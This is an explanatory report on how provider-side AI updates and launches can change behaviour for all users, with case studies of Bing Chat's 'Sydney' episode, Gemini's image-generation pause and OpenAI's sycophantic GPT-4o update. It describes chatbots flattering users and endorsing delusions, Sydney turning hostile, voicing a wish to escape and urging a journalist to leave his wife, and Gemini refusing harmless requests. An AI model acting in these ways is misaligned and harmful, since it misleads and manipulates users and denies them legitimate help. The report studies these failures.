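# AI model updates and launches that changed behavior for all users at once

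## What is a provider-side update, and why can one change reach every user at once?

A provider-side update is a change that a company makes to an AI model on its own servers and that users receive without installing or choosing anything. People who use ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Grok do not have a copy of the model. They type into a web page or an app, and the company's servers compute the answer. When the company changes something on those servers, anyone's next message can go to the changed system. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses the term "silent update" for changes that alter what users see and that the company does not disclose.

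Several such changes have gone wrong in public. In April 2025 OpenAI shipped a version of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered its users. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, failed in 2025 and again in 2026. Anthropic's Claude gave degraded answers in both years, and OpenAI's GPT-5 models had an odd verbal habit involving goblins. Two other well-known failures, Microsoft's Bing Chat (2023) and the image generator in Google's Gemini (2024), were new releases rather than updates, so neither company had an earlier version of the product to restore. Not every fault reached every user. One of the Claude faults began with 0.8% of requests to a single model and reached 16% in its worst hour, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

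These cases belong together because in each one, only the company could see what had changed or end the failure. Differences in reach, and in whether an older version existed, help explain why some failures ended within days and others lasted for weeks.

### The layers of a hosted assistant

The lowest layer is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Pre-training sets them by having the model predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Computing a new set usually takes weeks or months, so companies rarely replace the base model, and a replacement changes almost everything about the assistant at once. Returning to the previous model is much quicker than training a new one, if the company has kept the old weights and has servers free to run them.

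Post-training adjusts those weights to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, the company first trains the model on examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning. In that second stage the model writes responses to a prompt, the training system scores them, and an adjustment to the weights makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Each source of scores is a reward signal: one might measure correctness, another safety, another whether users like the answer. A simple way to write the total score of response *y* to prompt *x* is

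R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + …

where each *r* is a reward signal and each *w* the weight that the company gives it.

Small changes to this sum can have large effects. In an invented example, a blunt answer scores 1.0 for correctness and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If only correctness counts, training favors the blunt answer. If approval is added with a weight above 0.6, training favors the flattering one, even though the correctness signal is unchanged. Engineers can't remove the flattery by deleting a line from the finished weights, so the company has to train again or return to an older version. OpenAI released five major post-training updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in just under a year. The one in April 2025 took two days to roll out and about 24 hours to withdraw.

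The system prompt, the hidden instructions that the company places before every conversation, is far easier to change because it is ordinary text. An edit can alter tone, topics and refusals across the whole app within hours, and restoring the old text reverses it about as fast. OpenAI changed the prompt as a stopgap on the Sunday night before it began the GPT-4o rollback. Such a stopgap may only partly work, because a prompt steers the model without removing what it learned in training. Companies also use different prompts for different products. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that updates to the prompt in the Claude apps do not apply to developers who use the model through its programming interface.

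Product settings control which tools the model can use, whether it remembers past chats, and how much it reasons before it answers. Engineers can often change these settings by editing a configuration. A changed default is easy to overlook because it affects the people who never set the option themselves. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 to developers in November 2025, its *Changelog* recorded that the default reasoning setting was "none", whereas GPT-5's default had been "medium".

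The last thing a provider can update is the serving stack, which consists of the servers, routing, compilers and sampling code that turn stored weights into answers. At each step of an answer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word), and the sampling code picks one. A bug in that code, or a router that sends requests to the wrong machines, can spoil answers even when the weights are unchanged. Most changes to the serving stack are meant to improve speed or reduce cost. In February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for developers without changing its weights. In September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, it fixed an image-encoding bug that had made both models worse at interpreting pictures.

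Undoing a serving change can take minutes on one group of machines but much longer across all of them. Anthropic, which runs Claude on several kinds of hardware and through partner clouds, deployed a fix for its routing fault on 4 September 2025. The rollout was complete on Anthropic's own platform and Google's cloud by 16 September, and on Amazon's cloud by 18 September.

### Who can stay on an old version

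In a consumer app, the company picks the model version and can change it without telling users. Developers who build products on a model usually have more control. Their software calls the model through an application programming interface (API), and each request names the model to use. A dated name such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 refers to one fixed snapshot, and a developer who uses it has "pinned" the version. An undated name is often an alias that the company can point to a newer model. The alias deepseek-chat, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, stayed the same for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases.

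Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies on these practices. All nine offered versioned names through their APIs, but only two published a central list showing which snapshot each alias currently pointed to. Seven also ran consumer chatbots, and none of those seven disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot used. One person scored the companies from public documents and a co-author audited the evidence. A second scorer could reach slightly different counts, but the contrast between APIs and apps is too wide for that to matter much.

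OpenAI's alias chat-latest lets developers use the current ChatGPT model. OpenAI released or repointed the alias six times between 5 May and 24 November 2026, each time recommending other models for production use.

Pinning only delays a change, because providers eventually retire old models. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialized variants and as little as two weeks for previews, but reserves the right to move faster for safety or legal compliance. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice for publicly released models, after which requests to the old model fail. Providers sometimes also tell app users before they retire a whole model. In May 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT subscribers 90 days' notice for o3 and 30 days' for GPT-4.5, while leaving the API unchanged.

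Pinning a model version protects a developer against retraining but not against a fault in the serving stack. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* guarantees fixed weights for each model name, but the request router, the safety classifiers (programs that screen messages for harmful content) and the sampling logic can still change. If a pinned model starts to behave differently, Anthropic advises that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause.

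### Testing a change, and taking it back

Companies try to catch bad changes before they reach everyone. In an evaluation, engineers run the new version on a stored set of prompts and compare its scores with those of the old one. This is easy to repeat, but it covers only what somebody thought to include. In an A/B test, a small share of real users gets the new version, and the company compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's.

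A staged rollout then increases the new version's share of traffic in steps. Engineers call a small first step a canary release. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which a small fraction of traffic goes to the new version while the old one stays active, so that rolling back only requires returning that traffic to the old version. For changes to prompts, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends exposing 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours, and rolling back immediately if quality or user satisfaction drops.

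Some operators introduce changes more cautiously. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a large conversational assistant's move to a new design. At first, the new system processed requests while the old one still supplied every answer users saw. The new system then handled a little live traffic, with immediate fallback to the old one. The operators expanded it by region and language, keeping the old system ready throughout. They also logged each component separately so that they could withdraw a faulty one without removing the rest.

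A canary release helps only if someone measures what breaks. A fault that affects one conversation in 10,000 will almost certainly occur in a canary of 100,000 conversations, about ten times on average. But a dashboard of response times and error rates counts a fluent answer as a success even if it is wrong or flattering. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Some of that gap probably arose because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, but users were often the ones who reported bad output.

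### One bad update, a thousand failures

Sharing a model changes how much the number of failures varies from year to year, even when the average stays the same. Suppose a thousand services each run their own model, and each has a 1% chance per year of a bad update. If the bad updates are independent, about ten services fail in a typical year. The standard deviation is √(1000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1, and more than twenty services fail less than once in five centuries. The chance that all thousand fail in the same year is 0.01 to the thousandth power, which is effectively zero.

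If all thousand services instead run on one model with the same 1% chance of failing in a given year, they all fail together in one year out of a hundred, on average, and none fail in the other years. The expected number of failures per year is still 0.01 × 1000 = 10, but the standard deviation rises to about 99.5, and a planner now has to take seriously the possibility that every service fails at once.

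Real services fall between these extremes. If *n* services each fail with probability *p*, and any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of the number of failures is

n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1) ρ].

A correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 3.1 to about 32. Some correlation may remain even among services that use different models, because those models often share training data and methods, as *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out. The paper also explains that agents built on the same model can fail together on the same input, so a second agent used as a backup adds less safety than it appears to.

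Whether the shared model is worse overall depends on how harm grows with the number of simultaneous failures. If a thousand simultaneous failures do a hundred times the harm of ten, shared and separate models are equally bad on average. The shared model is worse if customers could otherwise switch from a failed service to a rival, because the rivals fail at the same time. But one large provider can afford more testing than a thousand small ones. If that cut the yearly chance of failure from 1% to 0.1%, the expected number of failures would fall from ten a year to one, though the worst case would still be a thousand. A single rollback would also end all thousand failures at once.

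Researchers call this kind of dependence algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with planting a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that it can lower the overall quality of decisions even without a sudden shock, and even when the shared algorithm is more accurate for each individual user. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against using the farming analogy to conclude that monoculture is bad. They discuss decisions such as hiring and lending, so their argument doesn't change the arithmetic of shared updates, but their caution does apply to assuming that correlated outcomes are worse.

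Version pinning and staged rollouts both make it less likely that a fault will hit all users at once. Pinning lets developers move to a new version in different months, so they don't all encounter its faults on the same day. With a staged rollout, a provider that catches a fault at 5% of traffic can stop it before it reaches everyone.

### Three intervals, and the difference between containment and repair

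When one change can reach everyone, the length of the failure matters as much as its likelihood. Three intervals make the cases comparable, and all of them begin when the failure begins:

- Time to notice ends when the company recognizes that something is wrong. Complaints from users do not stop this clock until the company acts on them or acknowledges them.
- Time to diagnose ends when the company finds the cause.
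- Time to reverse ends when the failure is over for all users, which may be well after the first fix goes out.

A company that knows which update preceded a problem can withdraw the update first and find the cause later. Engineers under pressure often do this.

Containment stops a bad behavior without removing its cause, for example by switching off a feature. Repair removes the cause, either by correcting the code or by changing the reward signals and training again. A rollback ends the failure by restoring the old version, but the faulty training recipe may still be in place for the next update. In the Microsoft incidents that Chen and colleagues studied, code bugs caused 21.5% of the failures, but code changes made up only 7.6% of the fixes. Rollbacks made up 15.2%, and improvised measures 22.4%. In one such measure, engineers slowed down a single customer whose requests were overloading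 a service.

Even a complete repair fixes only the system itself. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) notes that when software agents act through outside tools, irreversible effects elsewhere remain after the old configuration is restored. For example, restoring it cannot recall an email that an agent sent under the bad version.

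## What went wrong at the launches of Bing Chat and Gemini's image generator, and how were they contained?

Bing Chat and Gemini's image generator both failed in public soon after launch. Neither had an earlier version to restore, so Microsoft limited how long people could talk to Bing Chat, and Google switched off Gemini's images of people. Both restrictions came within days of wide publicity. They contained the bad behavior without fixing its causes, and each removed something that ordinary users wanted.

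### Bing Chat, 7 to 17 February 2023

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft opened a limited preview of the new Bing, a search engine with a built-in chatbot that ran web searches and composed answers from the results. The chatbot used GPT-4, which OpenAI did not release to the public until March, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023). Testers had to join a waiting list and sign in with a Microsoft account, so the release was staged in a sense, although it reached people in more than 169 countries.

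Within a week, testers were posting strange conversations. Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior* describes one in which the chatbot refused to list showings of *Avatar: The Way of Water*. It insisted that the year was still 2022 and that the film had not come out, then became hostile toward the user. On 14 February, *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023) reported complaints about hostile and emotional replies.

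That evening Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, chatted with Bing for two hours. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) recounts that the replies gave the chatbot's name as Sydney, expressed a wish to escape the search engine, declared love for Roose and urged him to leave his wife. Fortune (2023) quoted him as "deeply unsettled". The Times published his column on the morning of 16 February and also put the story on its front page. The programmer Simon Willison had collected some of the weirdest examples from other users on his blog. He later noted in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing* (Willison, 2023) that more than a million people had visited that page.

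Microsoft published its first response the night before Roose's column appeared, in *The new Bing & Edge*, a review of the preview's first seven days. The company reported that 71% of users had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs up, but acknowledged that in chats of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or give replies outside its "designed tone". Microsoft expected that most people would never see this. The approval figure was not evidence against a serious fault, because testers could like the answers to ordinary questions without ever having a conversation long enough to go wrong.

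Two days later, on 17 February, Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day. A turn was one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier conversation from the model's input. In the announcement, also titled *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft wrote that very long sessions could confuse the model and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

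That 1% understates how many conversations were long enough to go wrong, because Microsoft had seen problems from 15 questions onward. *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023) reports that a company spokesperson told Fortune that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages. If "messages" includes Bing's replies, 15 questions make about 30 messages, and between 1% and 10% of conversations got that far. If it counts only the user's messages, the share was about 10%. Most of these long conversations probably passed without incident. Microsoft later said "a handful" of cases had led to the cap, though that may include only the cases it knew about.

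### What the cap cost, and how Microsoft loosened it

The cap applied to everyone in the preview, including people who had never seen a hostile reply. Someone using Bing to compare holiday destinations or work through a coding problem lost the conversation's context after five questions. Ordinary web searches also counted toward the daily total.

Microsoft also added crude filters that ended a conversation when it touched on the chatbot's opinions or feelings. According to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*, "How are you?" and "What is Bing Chat?" both produced a stock apology and a refusal to continue. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* describes a backlash on social media.

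On 21 February, four days after imposing the cap, Microsoft raised it to six turns per conversation and 60 per day. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing and Edge* that many users had asked for longer chats and that it intended to bring them back. On 24 February, the daily limit rose to 100 and web searches stopped counting toward it (Neowin, *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update*, 2023). By 8 March, the limits were ten turns per conversation and 120 per day (Pureinfotech, *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits*, 2023). On 1 June, they reached 30 and 300 (Windows Central, *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*, 2023).

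Microsoft began working on the causes in the same weeks. Around 24 February, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, announced a new version of the system prompt, "Prompt v96", which he described as a precondition for longer conversations. Microsoft also introduced a tagging system, which gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* explains as a way to help the model distinguish between the user's words, text from search results and its own earlier replies.

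These changes seem to have helped. The June limit of 30 turns was twice the length at which Microsoft had first seen problems, and the company probably would not have allowed that if long chats still went wrong as they had in February. But the repair was gradual. In April Microsoft still listed the turn limit as its measure against what it called "conversational drift" and was still evaluating other approaches.

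### Where did "Sydney" come from?

A Microsoft spokesperson told the Verge that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature, based on earlier models, that the company began testing in India in late 2020. It is less clear why a chatbot using that name became hostile or declared its love, and people at Microsoft and elsewhere offered several explanations.

Microsoft's main explanation was the length of the chats. For each reply, the model receives the system prompt (which Microsoft called the "metaprompt"), the recent conversation, the user's latest message and the top search results. As a chat gets longer, the conversation takes up more of that input, and Microsoft believed this made the model lose track of which question it was answering. This accounts well for repetitive or irrelevant replies, but it doesn't by itself explain why replies became emotional.

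Microsoft explained the emotional replies differently, saying that the model tended to copy the user's tone. An angry user would get angry answers, and a user who asked about dark fantasies would get dark ones. Microsoft thought this took a lot of prompting. If so, a short cap on conversation length would suppress it too, because users would have little time to establish a tone.

Parakhin gave Willison a more specific account. Testers had overlooked what happened when a user wrote rude or strange statements over many turns. The model could mix up who had said what and start predicting the user's next message instead of replying. This failure is plausible because a language model works by continuing a text. If the text reads like a quarrel and the boundaries between the speakers are unclear, another insult is a likely continuation, whoever is supposed to be speaking. The tagging system directly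 addressed this problem. Parakhin's account explains insults aimed at rude users better than it explains a declaration of love to a journalist.

The system prompt may also have contributed. Willison suspected that it controlled much of Bing's behavior, and cited Parakhin's remarks about "Prompt v96", a new version that changed the chatbot's tone of voice. He also pointed to a leaked text that appeared to contain Bing's hidden instructions under the Sydney name. Instructions that used the codename would explain why the chatbot used it, but not why it was hostile.

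The remaining explanation is that the model needed more training. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft early in 2023 against rushing GPT-4 into Bing without more training. Some outside commentators argued that Microsoft had skipped the reinforcement learning that normally makes a chatbot polite. The reported warning makes this more plausible, but it doesn't show what training the model had received.

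Microsoft itself named three of these causes: conversation length, copied tone and confusion between speakers. Its February posts report no experiment that would separate them, and the remedies don't separate them either. A five-turn cap would suppress all three, and Microsoft introduced filters at the same time. By the time it lengthened conversations again, it had changed the tags, the prompt and the tone settings, all within about two weeks. More than one of these explanations could be true. A model with too little post-training might be especially prone to copying a user's tone, and a long conversation would give it more to copy.

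### The warnings before Bing's launch

On 23 November 2022, eleven weeks before Bing Chat's launch, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's public support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had become rude after he compared it with a robot named Sofia. When he threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen to him and that he was "irrelevant and doomed". Mollman could not independently confirm that the replies were authentic, but they closely resembled the ones that alarmed users the following February. The Microsoft representative who answered did not seem to know what Gupta was talking about. Willison guessed that nobody passed the thread on to the Bing team because it was so hard to understand.

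The complaint bears on Microsoft's main defense of the launch. Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, told Roose that such behavior "would be impossible to discover in the lab". On 21 February, Microsoft made the milder claim that internal testing would not typically turn up such long and intricate chats. Microsoft had done a good deal of testing. In the late summer of 2022, it and OpenAI began red teaming GPT-4, which meant deliberately attacking the model to see what harmful output it would produce. Microsoft later ran repeated rounds of red teaming on Bing itself. By April 2023, it was also using a second AI system to play a user and generate whole conversations for review.

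Microsoft had methods for testing conversations of many turns, but critics quoted in WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* thought it had rushed to launch without studying longer conversations closely enough. Scott may still have been right that employees would not talk to a search engine for two hours as Roose did. But if Gupta's account is accurate, a trial with real users had already exposed the problem, and Microsoft received a written report on the support forum but failed to pass it to the people preparing the launch.

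How relevant that warning was to Bing Chat depends on which model Gupta was using. Microsoft's statement about "earlier models" suggested an older system whose faults might have had little to do with GPT-4. But Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that some OpenAI employees believed the Indian tests in 2022 had used an unreleased version of GPT-4, according to a report in the NZ Herald. He had also heard that Microsoft ran the tests without approval from the safety board that the two companies shared. He said the board did nothing to stop the wider release after it learned from a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, disputed this account and denied that the tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model.

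Microsoft later reversed that denial and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026). The article summarizes a New Yorker investigation, which also found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft had gone ahead without the board's clearance. The confirmation supports the central part of Kokotajlo's account, but it doesn't prove that GPT-4 wrote the replies in Gupta's complaint, because Microsoft had been testing chatbots in India for two years and could have been running more than one. If GPT-4 did write them, Microsoft had an example of the February failure from the same model more than two months before the launch.

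### Gemini's images of people, February 2024

Google added image generation to its Gemini app at the start of February 2024, using Imagen 2, its model for turning text into pictures. Users found that it produced historically inaccurate images of people. Some of the most widely shared showed the founders of the United States, or German soldiers of the Second World War, as people of several ethnicities. Other users complained that Gemini refused to draw white people when asked. About three weeks after the launch, Google had to explain what had gone wrong.

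On 21 February Google acknowledged that some of the historical images were inaccurate. The next day it paused all generation of images of people. On 23 February a senior vice president published the company's explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), which gave two causes.

The first problem was a correction that Google had applied too widely. Image generators had often shown people of only one ethnicity when a request left it open, so Google tuned Gemini to show a range. This worked as intended for requests such as "football players" or "someone walking a dog", but the tuning did not allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. For example, a hypothetical rule might add variety whenever a request mentions people without stating their ethnicity. It would apply to "a football player" and also to "a German soldier in 1943", where the user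 expects the date and country to imply the ethnicity. To avoid the error, the rule would have to account for what the historical setting implies as well as what the request states.

The second cause, according to Raghavan, was that the model had become far more cautious "over time" than Google intended and had begun to refuse harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive. His examples of requests that should work include "a Black teacher in a classroom" and "a white veterinarian with a dog". He didn't explain whether "over time" meant during development or during the three weeks of public use. If he meant the three weeks of public use, part of the failure developed after launch, and a test before launch could have missed it.

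Raghavan also did not say where the faulty tuning was. It could have been in the weights of the image model, in instructions to the chatbot that passed requests to it, or in a step that rewrote those requests. The location affects how quickly Google could have acted, since an instruction is much faster to change than a model's weights. But removing the tuning might have returned Gemini to showing only one kind of person, which Google had set out to prevent.

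Raghavan said Google had drawn on earlier experience to tune the feature against three known traps: violent images, sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. He mentioned no specific warning about historical scenes and did not describe the tests that Google ran before launch. Gemini would have scored well on a test that checked only whether open-ended requests produced a variety of people. To catch the failure, testers also needed to include requests where variety was a mistake and count refusals of harmless requests as errors. Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before images of people came back.

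The pause stopped Gemini from generating any images of people, so users lost the modern, everyday scenes the tuning was designed for as well as the false historical ones. Gemini could still generate other kinds of images, and Raghavan stressed that the app was separate from Google Search and from the company's underlying models. Switching off the whole category was quick and left little room for error, because nobody had to decide which requests depended on historical context.

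Google named both causes one day after the pause, but the repair took about six months. On 28 August 2024 it announced that images of people would return with a new model, Imagen 3. Because Google replaced the image model, it is unclear from the return whether it corrected the original tuning or started again. Paying subscribers who wrote their requests in English got access first.

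## How did the sycophantic GPT-4o update pass testing, and how was it withdrawn?

An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse almost anything they proposed. The model had done well in OpenAI's offline tests and in a trial with real users, and the company launched it even though some of its own expert testers had doubts. OpenAI withdrew the update about five days after starting the rollout and, unlike Microsoft and Google, had an earlier version to restore.

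### What the flattery looked like

About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and some soon posted screenshots of its answers. Willison's (2025) favorite example came from a Reddit user who had proposed selling literal "shit on a stick" as a gag gift. ChatGPT called the idea "absolutely brilliant" and, according to the post's title, advised investing $30,000 in it.

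Other answers were more worrying. When a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully," according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who told ChatGPT they had saved a toaster from a runaway trolley, sacrificing three cows and two cats. ChatGPT reassured the user that this wasn't wrong, because it reflected their own priorities.

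Screenshots like these show that the model could produce such answers, but not how often it did. The trolley story was made up, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions another user who pretended to have paranoid delusions. But the same flattery also appeared in ordinary work. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, describes asking for feedback on an outline and receiving "amazing" and "a game-changer". She enjoyed the praise until she wondered whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate.

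### How the training went wrong

In its fuller account of 2 May, OpenAI blamed a combination of changes. Its engineers test many small adjustments to training separately, then combine them into one model. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, among other things. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that, together, the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

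As in the earlier example of blunt and flattering answers, a new signal can outweigh an old one that hasn't changed. Several changes can also do this together when none of them would alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.25 lower than an honest one, and that each of three new changes raises the flattering answer's relative score by 0.10. With one change the flattering answer still scores 0.15 lower, and with two it scores 0.05 lower, so training favors the honest answer. With all three it scores 0.05 higher, and training favors the flattering one. Engineers who tried each change alone would see no flattery, and would find the shrinking margin only if they measured it. Reinforcement learning applies the same preference across a great many prompts, so a small advantage can become a strong habit.

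User approval rewards agreement because people usually believe they are right. If users state opinions that are correct 80% of the time and press thumbs-up whenever an answer seems right to them, a model that always tells the truth gets a thumbs-up 80% of the time. A model that always agrees gets one every time, and its entire advantage comes from the 20% of cases where users are wrong and most need correcting.

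Real users are less predictable than that, but research supports the same conclusion. Georgetown Law cites a 2023 Anthropic study using 266 common misconceptions, in which models trained to predict human preferences often favored a convincingly written sycophantic answer over an accurate one. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) reports that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has suggested that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Users who give thumbs ratings are always judging answers to their own prompts.

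The timing of the ratings makes this worse, because a user can rate an answer seconds after reading it but may need months to learn that a business plan was bad. Even someone who grows tired of constant praise, as Goldman did, may already have approved the first few compliments.

Lambert, who writes about how companies train language models, also inferred that OpenAI had trained a separate model to predict whether a user would press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and had used its predictions as a reward. Such models more commonly learn from comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. A thumbs rating applies to a single answer, so it also depends on which users bother to press the button and what mood they are in. Lambert wondered who regularly presses thumbs-up at all. He thought the new reward had probably proved too easy to increase, since reinforcement learning tends to raise whichever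 reward is easiest to raise. A model can earn a thumbs-up much more easily by praising a user's plan than by improving it.

All this makes OpenAI's explanation plausible, but the company called it an "early assessment" and described no experiment in which it removed the changes one at a time. The thumbs signal could have been decisive or just one of several causes. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

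It also isn't entirely clear how new the thumbs signal was. In its first explanation, on 29 April, OpenAI described thumbs ratings as something it routinely used in training. In its second, it said this update had introduced an "additional reward signal" based on them. Willison and Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, took this to mean OpenAI had never used the ratings in this way before. The two statements are compatible if OpenAI had previously used the ratings more indirectly, for instance to select training examples.

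### What each test showed

The evaluations on stored prompts generally looked good. They covered math, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, but the company had no release test for sycophancy. Its research projects on related problems, such as mirroring the user and emotional reliance, were not yet part of the release process.

This was a surprising gap, because OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, explicitly prohibited sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, said he hoped OpenAI would now test for every goal in the document. Georgetown Law notes that two public sets of test questions about sycophancy already existed. A simple test might ask a factual question twice, once with the user's mistaken opinion attached, and count how often the answer changes. That might still have missed much of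 the April fault, since many of the notorious replies praised bad ideas without getting any facts wrong. A better test would have included foolish plans and checked whether the model criticized them.

OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly tested whether the model would help malicious users cause harm. They also covered high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health. The update presumably passed, because OpenAI runs its safety checks before it starts an A/B test. Someone who wants encouragement for a bad decision isn't malicious, so most of these evaluations didn't test for that case.

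The small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns in such trials. But the company had already trained the model to earn thumbs-up, so a high approval rate in the trial was weak evidence of quality. If users gave a thumbs-up to flattery, flattery raised both the training score and the test result. A larger trial would have measured the same misleading approval more precisely. A longer one might have helped if people had tired of the praise. OpenAI later acknowledged that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to reveal the problem.

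Only the least formal check raised doubts. Before each launch, experienced employees spend time talking to the new model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some who tested this update reported that its behavior felt slightly off, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing", which could mean that nobody had listed it as something to look for or that no tester reported it.

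### Why the launch went ahead

OpenAI described the decision to launch the update as a choice between good metrics and some testers' subjective impressions. It went ahead because users in the trial had responded positively, and later called this "the wrong call".

Lambert found the mistake understandable. He estimated that OpenAI had checked hundreds of signals before release, and nearly all looked strong. He argued that researchers learn to trust what they can measure, and that new models often feel strange in ways that are hard to define. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, was much harsher in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. He argued that if experts feel uneasy about a model, the company has to find out why before deciding to launch, and he would have given the testers a veto.

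How much weight OpenAI should have given the testers' doubts depends partly on how often they had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. The more often they did, the less reason OpenAI had to act on their unease about this one. OpenAI's account doesn't include that history. Even if false alarms were common, asking the testers to write down the conversations that bothered them would have been a small burden compared with a public rollback.

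The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarizes a November 2025 New York Times investigation that reported an internal dispute at OpenAI. A version known internally as "HH" did best in A/B tests because users returned to ChatGPT more often. The Model Behavior team, which handled ChatGPT's tone, found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Management approved it anyway to prioritize engagement. The newspaper also reported that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

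OpenAI and the Times both report that the A/B test favored the new version and that the company overruled employees who objected. Return visits also fit OpenAI's description of its trials, which included usage patterns. The accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI said the testers had a vague sense that something was wrong, while the Times reported that a team had identified the fault by name. A specific warning about flattery would make the decision harder to defend, because OpenAI could have checked it in an afternoon by asking the model to judge some bad ideas.

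At launch, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised the update's intelligence and personality but conceded that the model "glazes too much", slang for flattering, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). His comment makes the more specific warning easier to believe. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", so it knew about the tendency, even if it didn't expect this update to make it so much worse.

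Some people in Lambert's circle suspected that OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose, to keep users coming back. Lambert rejected this in May 2025, saying that the people who trained model behavior at the leading companies weren't thinking about user retention. The later Times report weakens that defense but doesn't contradict it, because the people who train a model may care about different things from the managers who approve its release. Neither account shows that OpenAI intended the flattery. It seems more likely that managers treated return visits as a sign of a better product and discounted the people who disagreed.

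Georgetown Law adds that OpenAI had lost many safety researchers in the previous year and that, two weeks before the launch, the Financial Times had reported large cuts to the time and resources for safety testing. These cuts may have contributed, since a larger team might have finished a sycophancy test sooner. But more time for the existing tests would probably not have helped, because none of them measured sycophancy.

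### From rollout to rollback

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's account of 2 May.

- Thursday 24 April: OpenAI began the rollout.
- Friday 25 April: OpenAI completed it. The entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentioned better memory, stronger problem-solving and "subtle changes" to the way the model responded.
- Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April: OpenAI monitored early usage, internal signals and user feedback. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it expected, and late that night it changed the system prompt.
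- Monday 28 April: OpenAI began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.
- Tuesday 29 April: Altman announced that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow, he hoped, later that day. OpenAI published its first explanation.
- Friday 2 May: OpenAI published its fuller explanation.

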